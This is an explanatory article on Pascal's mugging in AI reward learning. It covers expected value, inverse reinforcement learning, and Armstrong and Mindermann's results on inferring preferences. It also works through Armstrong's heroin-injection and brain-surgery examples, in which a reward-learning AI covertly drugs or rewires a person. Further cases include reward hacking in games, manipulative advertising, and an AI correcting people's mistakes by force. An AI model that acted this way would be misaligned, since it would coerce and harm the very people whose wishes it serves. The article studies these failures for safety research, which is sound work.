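# Pascal's mugging in AI reward learning

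## Reward learning, expected value and Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging in reward learning is a possible failure of artificial agents that learn what a person wants and act on it. Such an agent may be almost sure that it has understood the person, yet act on a rival hypothesis about the person's wishes to which it gives a probability of a millionth or less. It does so because it multiplies probabilities by stakes, and the stakes under that hypothesis are enormous. Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017) describes a case in which this reasoning leads an AI to perform brain surgery on the person it is supposed to serve. The name comes from an older puzzle in decision theory, in which a stranger uses only a story to persuade a careful reasoner to hand over his wallet.

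### Rewards, policies and expected value

A reward function, written R, is a rule that scores what happens and represents what someone wants. In chess, for example, the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all others. Keeping the queen has no reward of its own, so a player protects it only because it helps to win. A policy, written π, is what an agent or a human does in every situation. A chess policy assigns a move to each position, including positions that never come up in play.

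Actions seldom have certain results, so the score of a policy has to be an average. This average is the policy's expected value, V(R, π), which is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under the policy. A chess policy that wins half its games, loses three in ten and draws the rest has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2. V*(R) is the highest expected value that any policy can reach for a given R, and an agent that maximises expected reward looks for a policy that reaches it.

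In most of life, unlike in chess, writing down the reward function R is harder than finding the policy. Van Roy begins with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and so lost his food, his water and his daughter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a learning agent in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to race but rewarded it for its score, and it never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it pile up points by crashing round in circles.

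Most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this will not last. They derive conditions under which nearly any fixed reward function over outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. In their model, the danger comes from competence. A robot running on an untrained neural network just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to get a high score. On their account, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information, by hand or through data, to specify a safe reward function.

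### Learning the reward instead of writing it

Reward learning, or value learning, means trying to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour or feedback and then acting on it. In one branch, inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes a person's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons to prefer this to plain imitation. An agent that knows only what a person does cannot outperform that person and may not know how to act in a new environment, whereas a reward function is short and still applies there.

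Another branch of reward learning uses human comparisons. In the method Van Roy describes, a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The method models the probability of picking the first as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal totals give 0.5, and a first total that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. The learner then adjusts its reward function to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

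Learned rewards also go wrong. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. People comparing clips preferred those where the character climbed the ladder, since that was progress. The learner inferred that people valued the climb itself, and the resulting agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

A learner that can be this wrong should not be certain. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes one way to represent uncertainty about values, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over different sets of values and updates it as evidence arrives. In Van Roy's retelling of the Midas story, a genie that knew it might have misunderstood the king could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" Doubt about the reward is therefore a well-motivated safety feature, but it also makes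 a mugging possible, because an agent that considers many hypotheses needs a rule for combining them.

### How the hypotheses combine

The standard rule is again expected value, with a second layer of averaging over hypotheses about R. The agent scores each policy under each hypothesis and weights the scores by the probabilities of the hypotheses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) contains a proof, adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, that a policy is best under an uncertain reward function exactly when it is best for the probability-weighted average of the candidates. Because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, the agent can average the rewards first and plan afterwards. The lemma applies to an agent whose uncertainty about R does not change while it acts. Even if such an agent is 99 per cent sure of one reward function, it pursues a blend of all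 the candidates, and each candidate's share in the blend depends on the size of its scores as well as on its probability.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an apprentice agent has learned the reward of every tile in a grid except one, which lies on the short route to the goal. When the agent plans with the average reward, it crosses the unknown tile, because that route's estimated value is 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the detour. When it instead plans with the average minus two standard deviations, which penalizes uncertainty, the short route's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

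A household AI, for example, might have to decide whether to throw out a pile of old letters. It gives a probability of 99 per cent to hypothesis A, that the letters are rubbish and clearing them off the desk is worth 1 unit to their owner, and 1 per cent to hypothesis B, that they are keepsakes and losing them would be worth −500 units. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01, and leaving them has an expected value of 0, so the AI leaves them. Most people would call this good sense, even though the AI has acted on a hypothesis that it considers very probably false.

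We can now add hypothesis C, that the owner wants every paper in the house shredded, including deeds and passports, and would value this at 10 billion units. We give C a probability of one in a million and reduce A's probability by the same amount.

| Action | If A is true (about 99%) | If B is true (1%) | If C is true (0.0001%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw out the letters | 1 | −500 | 0 | about −4 |
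| Leave everything alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shred every paper in the house | −1,000 | −1,500 | 10,000,000,000 | about 8,995 |

The AI starts shredding. If the stake under C had been 10 million units, the expected value of shredding would have been about −995, and the AI would have left the papers alone. It switches to shredding when the stake reaches roughly one billion units. The owner behaves the same way above and below that threshold, and the AI is equally confident that the owner would be appalled.

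The AI can learn from the owner's behaviour that C is improbable, as it has in the example, but behaviour alone cannot reduce that probability to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with every observed policy if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, their term for the link between what people want and what they do. For example, an owner who guards his papers might want them shredded but be very bad at getting what he wants.

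The size of the stake is even harder to learn from behaviour, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the best policy for it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as harmless, which is true for an agent with a single reward function. But when an agent averages over several reward functions, the multipliers determine which one has the most influence on its policy.

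### Pascal's wager and the mugger

Blaise Pascal's famous seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on the existence of God follows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's description of the argument as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* gives illustrative numbers. If God exists, believers receive an infinite reward and unbelievers an infinite punishment; if not, believers get 250 units of happiness from their lives and unbelievers 200. Reversing the two finite figures, so that unbelievers are happier if God does not exist, doesn't change the result, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite and exceeds any finite amount of happiness.

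The infinite reward that gives Pascal's wager its strength also makes it easy to escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, points this out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the post on the blog Overcoming Bias that gave the problem its name. For every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven. All the rewards are infinite and therefore the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel. Yudkowsky wanted to know what happens when the stakes are finite.

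In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

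The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected value depends on how small the chance is that the threat is real. Yudkowsky measures that chance with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Describing magic powers from outside the Matrix takes a long program, so their probability is minute, but a short program can describe a huge number. The threat can therefore grow faster than its probability shrinks. If one more arrow adds ten bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the first such step, from 27 to 7.6 trillion, multiplies the number of lives by about 280 billion, and later steps multiply it by far more. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a decimal point followed by as many zeros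 as the Bible has characters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction leaves it, for practical purposes, unchanged.

One commenter on the post objected that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. This may not be true of beings from outside the Matrix, whose habits nobody knows. But with stakes this large, even a tiny imbalance in either direction would settle the decision, and an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence.

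Yudkowsky's worry was about machines from the start. A person would laugh at the stranger and walk on, but a program that multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability would not dismiss the threat unless someone designed it to. Tiny differences in probability between far-fetched scenarios would determine its choices, and the fate of the Earth would barely affect them. He considered penalising hypotheses that need vast computations, but saw that this would also make real galaxies seem less likely than lights on a painted backdrop, and he left the problem open.

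### Bostrom's arithmetic

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a three-page dialogue in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that such a man keeps his promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still declines, with good reason, because the probability of payment falls as the offer rises. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

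The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. Pascal has admitted that he maximises expected utility, that he measures utility in happy days of life, that 2,000 days are twice as good to him as 1,000, and that there is no upper limit. The mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will use them to keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 Util, so an offer of 10 quadrillion happy days would be exactly fair (10 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 1). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would gain an expected 100 Utils by giving up 1, a net gain of 99. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

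The mugging works because Pascal named one probability for any promise the mugger might make, "however extravagantly generous", and keeps to it when the offer rises from 10 quadrillion days to 1,000 quadrillion. To refuse consistently, he would have needed a probability below one in 1,000 quadrillion for the larger offer, and a still lower one for the next. He had made that kind of adjustment unprompted when the offers were in livres. The argument therefore requires utilities without an upper bound and probabilities that do not fall as fast as the utilities rise. It does not require infinite utilities. When Pascal begins to wonder whether he is confused about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Doubts about infinite quantities may be a reason to dismiss Pascal's wager, but they do not affect the mugging.

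A finite reward outweighs what the reasoner gives up only when its size times its probability is greater, as with the billion units in the case of the shredded papers, whereas the infinite reward in Pascal's wager outweighs any finite loss at any probability above zero.

### A mugging without a mugger

Bostrom's mugger decides how large a reward to promise after hearing how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his word. He has an obvious motive to lie, and a victim can hold that against him or refuse on principle to deal with extortionists. A reward-learning AI has nobody to suspect, because its extravagant hypothesis is one of the reward functions it was built to consider. According to Armstrong's post, how much value the AI could get after the surgery depends entirely on which reward functions the designers allow. If they allow enough of them, one is likely to assign an enormous reward to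 some odd condition, even if nobody intended it.

The loss also falls on someone else. Pascal loses his own 10 livres, whereas in reward learning the AI makes what it calculates to be an excellent bet and a person bears the loss, even though the AI had been nearly certain, and correct, about what that person wanted. Yudkowsky's machine already gambled with other people's stakes, but only after a stranger made a threat. Armstrong's AI can act without a stranger's threat, and its surgery changes the person whose wishes are in question. Answering a reader, Armstrong described the operation as an example of how an AI could turn people into the humans it wants them to be.

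## The heroin example and what it means to override a preference

An AI that changes people also changes the behaviour it uses to learn what they want. If someone acts differently after brain surgery or a drug, the AI has to judge whether the intervention gave them new wishes or forced them to act against the ones they had. Both explanations can fit everything the person does, so the AI needs something other than behaviour to decide between them.

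### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann model a human as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and bias. If a chess player wants to win but falls into deep traps because she looks only two moves ahead, the wish to win belongs to R and the two-move limit belongs to p. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with this reward function and planner would behave exactly as the real person does.

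The AI in this model already knows the person's whole policy, including how they would act in situations that never arise, so observing more cannot help it. It can only choose among the compatible pairs.

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, shows the difficulty with a simple agent. Its whole algorithm is to start by pressing button 0 every turn, and to switch between button 0 and button 1 each time an outside observer presses a button marked X. Perhaps the agent values pressing button 0, and X works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values pressing button 1, and the first press of X frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure, and the agent is rational throughout. One reader replied that biology could decide between these, since a press of X that lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness must have damaged it. But this assumes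 that people want what evolution selected for, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider certainly false.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The owner who guards his papers but may want them shredded illustrates Theorem 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. In the owner's case, this planner would make him guard his papers whatever he wanted. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy.

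Reward functions are hard to infer even when the agent is perfectly rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity in one standard setting. An observer cannot distinguish a reward r(s, a), for taking action a in state s, from r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s). Here s′ is the next state, p(s′|s, a) is its probability, β is the discount on future rewards and h is any function of the state. The extra terms add an amount when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, so they cancel over time and the best policy stays the same.

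Irrationality creates a worse ambiguity, because opposite actions can now be optimal under different candidate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, V*(R) − V(R, π), which is how far the policy π falls short of the best policy under the reward function R. They use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if an AI knows nothing about R, any policy it follows will have, under some reward function, at least half of the worst regret possible in that environment.

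The paper compares its result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A policy is a fact about what someone does. To infer from it what would be good for them, the AI needs a premise about how their wishes and actions are connected.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether Occam's razor can exclude planners such as one that turns every wish into guarding papers. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, which Solomonoff induction also uses. They construct three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that nobody would accept as an account of a real person.

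| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 everywhere | They want nothing and act as they do anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, and never make a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do, and lose 1 point at every step |

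The three degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying the planner p to the reward function R gives the policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. Adding a penalty for running time does not make Occam's razor work either, although the proof for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs then needs an extra assumption about the form in which planners receive reward functions.

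Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and they add almost no complexity. Describing a person as seeking health with moderate success is therefore about as simple, on this measure, as describing them as seeking illness and acting against that goal. An AI that picked the second description would try to make the person ill.

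These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the program for the correct pair is a single character. The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any pair we would recognise as reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that such a pair must contain the size of every bias in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

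A critic can answer that this evidence shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, as the conjecture requires. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might do so from real wishes and biases. The argument might also prove too much, since a similar one can be made about physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and they too could choose a degenerate division, with empty initial conditions and one law that lists everything that happens.

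The objection counts against the conjecture, which remains unproved, but not against the result about minus signs. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its negative would be nearly as simple. The comparison with physics also fails because an AI has to act on one reward function or the other, whereas two theories that agree on every event predict events equally well.

### Normative assumptions

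People often agree in their everyday judgements of each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions which they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives three examples: people are at least weakly rational, a particular case of anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias, and people often fail to think of actions they have never seen.

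People disagree about how many such assumptions an AI would need. In the comments on the post about the buttons, a reader described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this one observation, with its obvious interpretation, was enough to rule out the idea that he was anti-rational or wanted nothing. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude many reward functions. But he replied that a great many wrong ones would remain, often simpler than the right one, and that someone who kept adding constraints until no wrong ones were left would in effect be writing the right one by hand. The reader still expected a modest set of test cases to be enough, and neither had a proof. Another reader warned that an assumption can mislead. If human actions make a dystopia more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands,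 an AI that assumes people are good at getting what they want will infer that they want the dystopia.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples teach the AI what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that a few examples are not enough to tell them apart. The AI would then treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict, as evidence that a human wrote those words. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect actions more than approval. Someone who takes a drug and wishes they hadn't would give such an AI useful evidence, unless the drug had also changed what they approve of.

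Looking inside a person's head could also help reveal her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has a better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the calculation behind it differs. But to infer her wishes from that calculation, an observer would have to know which part of Alice's brain represents "cards" and which represents "Bob", which again requires assumptions.

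Most technical work makes its normative assumption by choosing a model of human error. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which people take each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so worse mistakes are rarer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much this choice affects what an observer can infer. An observer who assumes only that a learner's average losses shrink towards zero can infer the preferred action in each state, but nothing general about the other preferences. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead lets the observer bound the error in the whole inferred reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which no human does. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far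 real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferences go wrong. They regard the true link between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture in a simple model.

Experiments on the person can replace some of these assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. Suppose one user correctly perceives 90 per cent of successes but mistakes 10 per cent of failures for successes. Options that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time will appear to this user to succeed 74 and 42 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really do succeed 74 and 42 per cent of the time would make choices with exactly the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart.

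The observer can better detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about an option they already trust. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test works because the observer already knows that the user is one of these two types and how each type learns. Without that knowledge, Theorem 1 applies again, since a user who stays with a failing option might like it.

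### Feast or heroin

Armstrong's 2017 heroin example, which differs from a heroin model he used in 2016, reduces the problem to two choices. An AI can secretly inject a person with heroin or leave them alone. The person then chooses between heroin and a massive feast. After an injection they choose more heroin, and without one they choose the feast. The AI knows this policy for certain when it decides whether to inject.

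Armstrong considers three reward functions. Pleasure assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast. Enjoyment, his term for pleasure that common judgement endorses as genuine, assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to the feast. The twisted reward, R′, equals enjoyment if the AI leaves the person alone and pleasure if it injects them with heroin. More generally, a twisted reward matches the standard reward (the one that reasonable judgement would ascribe to the person) until someone interferes, then switches to a substitute.

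| Reward function | Heroin after injection | Feast after injection | Heroin without injection | Feast without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Twisted (R′) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

He combines these with two planners. The rational planner always chooses the option with the higher score. The override planner does the same if there is no injection, but after an injection it chooses heroin whatever the reward function is.

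Pleasure doesn't fit the person's behaviour under either planner, because both planners would then choose heroin even without an injection. Enjoyment with the rational planner also fails, because it predicts that an injected person will go to the feast, so three pairs remain.

| Compatible pair | What it implies about the injection | Value of injecting | Value of abstaining | The AI should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
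| Override planner, enjoyment | It forces the person to act against their wishes | 0 | 1/2 | abstain |
| Rational planner, twisted reward | Heroin is now what the person wants, and they choose it freely | 1 | 1/2 | inject |
| Override planner, twisted reward | It forces the person, but by coincidence into what they want | 1 | 1/2 | inject |

Most people would accept only the pair that combines the override planner with enjoyment. The behaviour does not favour that pair over the others, and two of the three compatible pairs recommend the injection. The recommendation depends only on the reward function, because the AI already knows what the person will do and needs the reward function to score it.

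A preference for simplicity helps little here. The account that most people would accept contains the same "if injected" clause that may make the twisted reward look contrived, but puts it in the planner instead of the reward function. Armstrong remarks that twisted rewards are not always more complicated than ordinary ones.

A twisted reward is also hard to catch by testing, because it agrees with the standard reward wherever nobody has interfered. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as still standing, describes an AI that controls two railway switches. Its values match the human ones for three of the four combinations of switch positions, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. In the paper's model, if people regard no outcome as perfect, an error about a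 single state is enough to allow a catastrophic set of values. In the heroin example, the state after the injection could be the one the AI gets wrong.

### Overriding as regret

Under the override planner, the injection forces the person, and Armstrong used regret, this time the human's, to measure that force. The larger V*(R) − V(R, π) is, the more the AI's action overrides the reward function R. Here π is the person's actual behaviour, and both values refer to the situation the AI has created.

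If R is enjoyment, an injected person chooses heroin, worth 0, when they could have had the feast, worth 1/2. The regret is 1/2, and the AI has overridden their preference. Without an injection, they choose the feast and the regret is 0. If R is the twisted reward, the regret is 0 in both cases, and the injection does not count as an override.

Under this definition, an overridden person keeps the same reward function, and the override is the gap between that function and what they now do. Armstrong argues that even if the AI seems only to have made the person less rational, it has in effect made them work for a different reward, because behaviour that serves one reward function badly will serve some other one better. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply the definition to advertising. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they really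 like the products, but regret under their actual reward function would reveal the manipulation.

On this definition, an AI can harm someone without overriding their preferences. If the AI locked away the feast and left the person only heroin, they would lose the 1/2 they might have enjoyed. But their regret would be 0, because no behaviour open to them could have done better.

We can apply the definition only once someone has supplied R. Armstrong notes that one can also model people as wanting opiates and being irrational unless injected. For example, we can take pleasure as the reward function, with a planner that is rational after an injection and otherwise always chooses the feast. This pair also fits the observed behaviour. A person whom the AI leaves alone now gets 1/3 when they could have had 1, a regret of 2/3, while an injected person has no regret, so under this model the AI overrides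 people's preferences by not drugging them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for people whose preferences change over time. Two situations can have the same formal structure even though we approve of the AI's influence in one and condemn it in the other, so the structure alone cannot determine which influence is legitimate.

More strangely, the definition implies that an AI can override a person's preference by doing nothing, even when everyone agrees about R. Suppose the AI leaves the person alone and they absent-mindedly eat a sandwich, worth 1/5 in enjoyment, when they could have had the feast. Their regret is 1/2 − 1/5 = 3/10, so the AI has overridden their preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and say that there is "no natural zero or default" from which to measure interference. An AI that aims to reduce overriding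 would therefore have a reason to correct every human mistake, by force if necessary, a possibility they explore in the same appendix.

Armstrong partly defends this, arguing that an AI that had learned what we want and then watched us fail to get it would not be doing its job. But he also compares the problem to giving an instruction to reduce suffering, hoping for cures for disease, and getting a world in which nobody is allowed to feel the slightest unpleasant emotion. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which we would normally use to distinguish helping someone from taking over their life.

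Armstrong suggests another measure that comes closer to that distinction, which is whether the person's behaviour would change if their reward function were different. An absent-minded person who disliked feasts and loved sandwiches would behave differently from one who loved feasts, even if both made mistakes. Under the override planner, an injected person chooses heroin regardless of what they want. This measure also detects force when the override planner is paired with the twisted reward, where the regret is 0 only because the forced choice happens to be the right one. But it still depends on the planner, which behaviour does not reveal either.

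### When the AI is unsure

Suppose the AI averages over reward functions, as the household AI did with the letters, and gives the twisted reward probability ε and enjoyment probability 1 − ε. The calculation below is ours and uses Armstrong's values.

If the AI injects, the person chooses heroin, which is worth 1 under the twisted reward and 0 under enjoyment. The expected value is ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε. If the AI abstains, the person chooses the feast, which is worth 1/2 under both reward functions because they agree when there is no injection. The AI therefore injects only if ε is greater than 1/2.

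The threshold is exactly one half because both possible mistakes lose the same amount of reward. Injecting someone whose reward function is enjoyment loses 1/2, and so does abstaining when the twisted reward is correct, so the AI follows the more probable hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann expect any sensible set of normative assumptions to make ε, the probability of the twisted reward, very small. If ε is 0.001, injecting has an expected reward of 0.001 and abstaining has 0.5, so the AI abstains. It would inject only if heroin were worth more than 500 under the twisted reward, instead of 1.

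## The brain surgery example and the condition for the mugging

In the heroin example, the injection had one fixed result, worth at most 1 to the AI. In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, Armstrong gives the AI a much more powerful intervention. It can operate on a person's brain and make them follow any policy it chooses. It can therefore make the person pursue whatever would give the AI the highest score.

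### Choosing a reward for the rewired person

Armstrong writes S for the surgery and ¬S for its absence. Without surgery, the person follows their ordinary policy, π_STA, which Armstrong assumes is optimal for the standard reward, R_STA. With surgery, they follow π_MAX, a policy that is optimal for some other reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the same choice in an appendix. They give every state an extra label, 0 or 1, which never changes and affects only how the person behaves. The AI makes a single move at the start. If it picks 0, the person behaves as usual. If it picks 1, it must name a substitute reward function, and the person then acts as a perfect maximiser of that function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that there is no theoretical limit on how successfully an agent could manipulate human actions.

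The AI finds the best substitute by calculating how much value it could obtain after the surgery under each reward function that its designers allow. R_MAX is the reward function with the highest result, and Ω is that result. Suppose the designers allow three reward functions. After the appropriate surgery, the AI could obtain 80 points under one that rewards painting, 100 under one that rewards friendship and 5,000 under one that rewards never eating. R_MAX is then the reward for never eating, and Ω is 5,000, regardless of whether anyone has ever wanted to starve.

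The twisted reward, R′, equals R_STA without surgery and R_MAX with it. The compatible pairs are the same three as in the heroin example: the standard reward with a planner that the surgery overrides, and the twisted reward with either planner.

Armstrong gives the two pairs that contain R′ a combined probability of ε. If the AI assigns nine in ten million to one of them and one in ten million to the other, ε is one in a million. Only the total matters, because both pairs score the surgery the same way.

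Setting ε to zero would end the problem, but Armstrong rejects this because "good Bayesians" would not do it. A Bayesian learner updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so a learner that has wrongly ruled out a hypothesis can never correct the mistake.

In this example, however, the AI gains little from keeping an open mind. All three pairs predict the same behaviour, so ε stays at the value set by the designers' normative assumptions unless the AI finds some other kind of evidence about what people want.

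### The condition for surgery

According to Armstrong's post, the AI will operate if εΩ > V*(R_STA). He calls this a slight simplification and gives the full comparison in a follow-up post, *Rationalising humans* (2017).

If the AI does not operate, R_STA and R′ agree, so it expects V(R_STA, π_STA) whichever of them is correct. If it operates, there are two possibilities. With probability ε the twisted reward is correct, and the result is worth Ω. With probability 1 − ε the standard reward is correct, and the person is now following a policy designed for something else, which is worth V(R_STA, π_MAX). The AI therefore operates if

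εΩ + (1 − ε)V(R_STA, π_MAX) > V(R_STA, π_STA).

This reduces to the simplified condition, apart from a negligible difference, when the person's ordinary policy is already the best for R_STA and the rewired person's life is worth 0 under R_STA. If the ordinary policy is not the best, the AI has another reason to operate, which is to make the person rational.

The numbers below are ours. Suppose the person's ordinary life is worth 100 under R_STA, which is the most they could achieve, and ε is one in a million.

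| Value of the rewired life under R_STA | The AI operates if Ω is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 50 million |
| 0 | 100 million |
| −1,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| −1,000,000 | about 1 trillion |

In the third row, for example, εΩ has to exceed 100 + 0.999999 × 1,000 = 1,099.999, so Ω has to exceed about 1.1 billion. If Ω is 2 billion, the expected value is about 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 for operating and 100 for leaving the person alone. The AI therefore operates, even though it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it will turn a life worth 100 into one worth −1,000.

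The AI gives the damage almost its full weight in this calculation. If designers teach it that people hate coercion, V(R_STA, π_MAX) falls and the threshold rises roughly in proportion, but the threshold remains finite as long as the damage is finite.

The full condition can also change which substitute the AI picks. Suppose one substitute offers 2 billion and leaves the person with −1,000 under the standard reward, while another offers 1.5 billion and leaves them with −100. Their expected values are about 1,000 and about 1,400, so the AI chooses the second, even though the first has the higher Ω. Armstrong mentions this kind of compromise in the follow-up post.

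### How large Ω can be

Because Ω depends on which rewards the designers allow, Armstrong did not claim it is large enough in practice. In the follow-up, he says he had wondered whether any reward could be high enough to overcome ε.

A reader of the original post doubted that the example was a mugging. Yudkowsky's stranger can name any number, but π_MAX is a policy that a human can carry out, so the reader thought the rewards stayed within the usual range.

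Armstrong replied by comparing two reward functions. R₀ is a reasonable, complex human reward, and R₁ is "the human doesn't eat". An unmodified human would be terrible at R₁, but a modified one could get the maximum score on it far more easily than an unmodified human could on R₀. The AI is therefore comparing a practical upper bound, the most a real person can get from R₀, with the theoretical upper bound of R₁, and it chooses R₁ because that theoretical bound is so high.

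The reader said the example had been misleading because preventing someone from eating seemed to save only the cost of their food, while brain surgery costs between 50,000 and 150,000 dollars. The AI therefore appeared to be paying a lot for a small gain. The reader then accepted that the mathematics does not imply this. R₁ is the number that the reward function assigns to not eating, and the designers may have allowed one function that assigns 10 and another that assigns 10 billion to the same behaviour.

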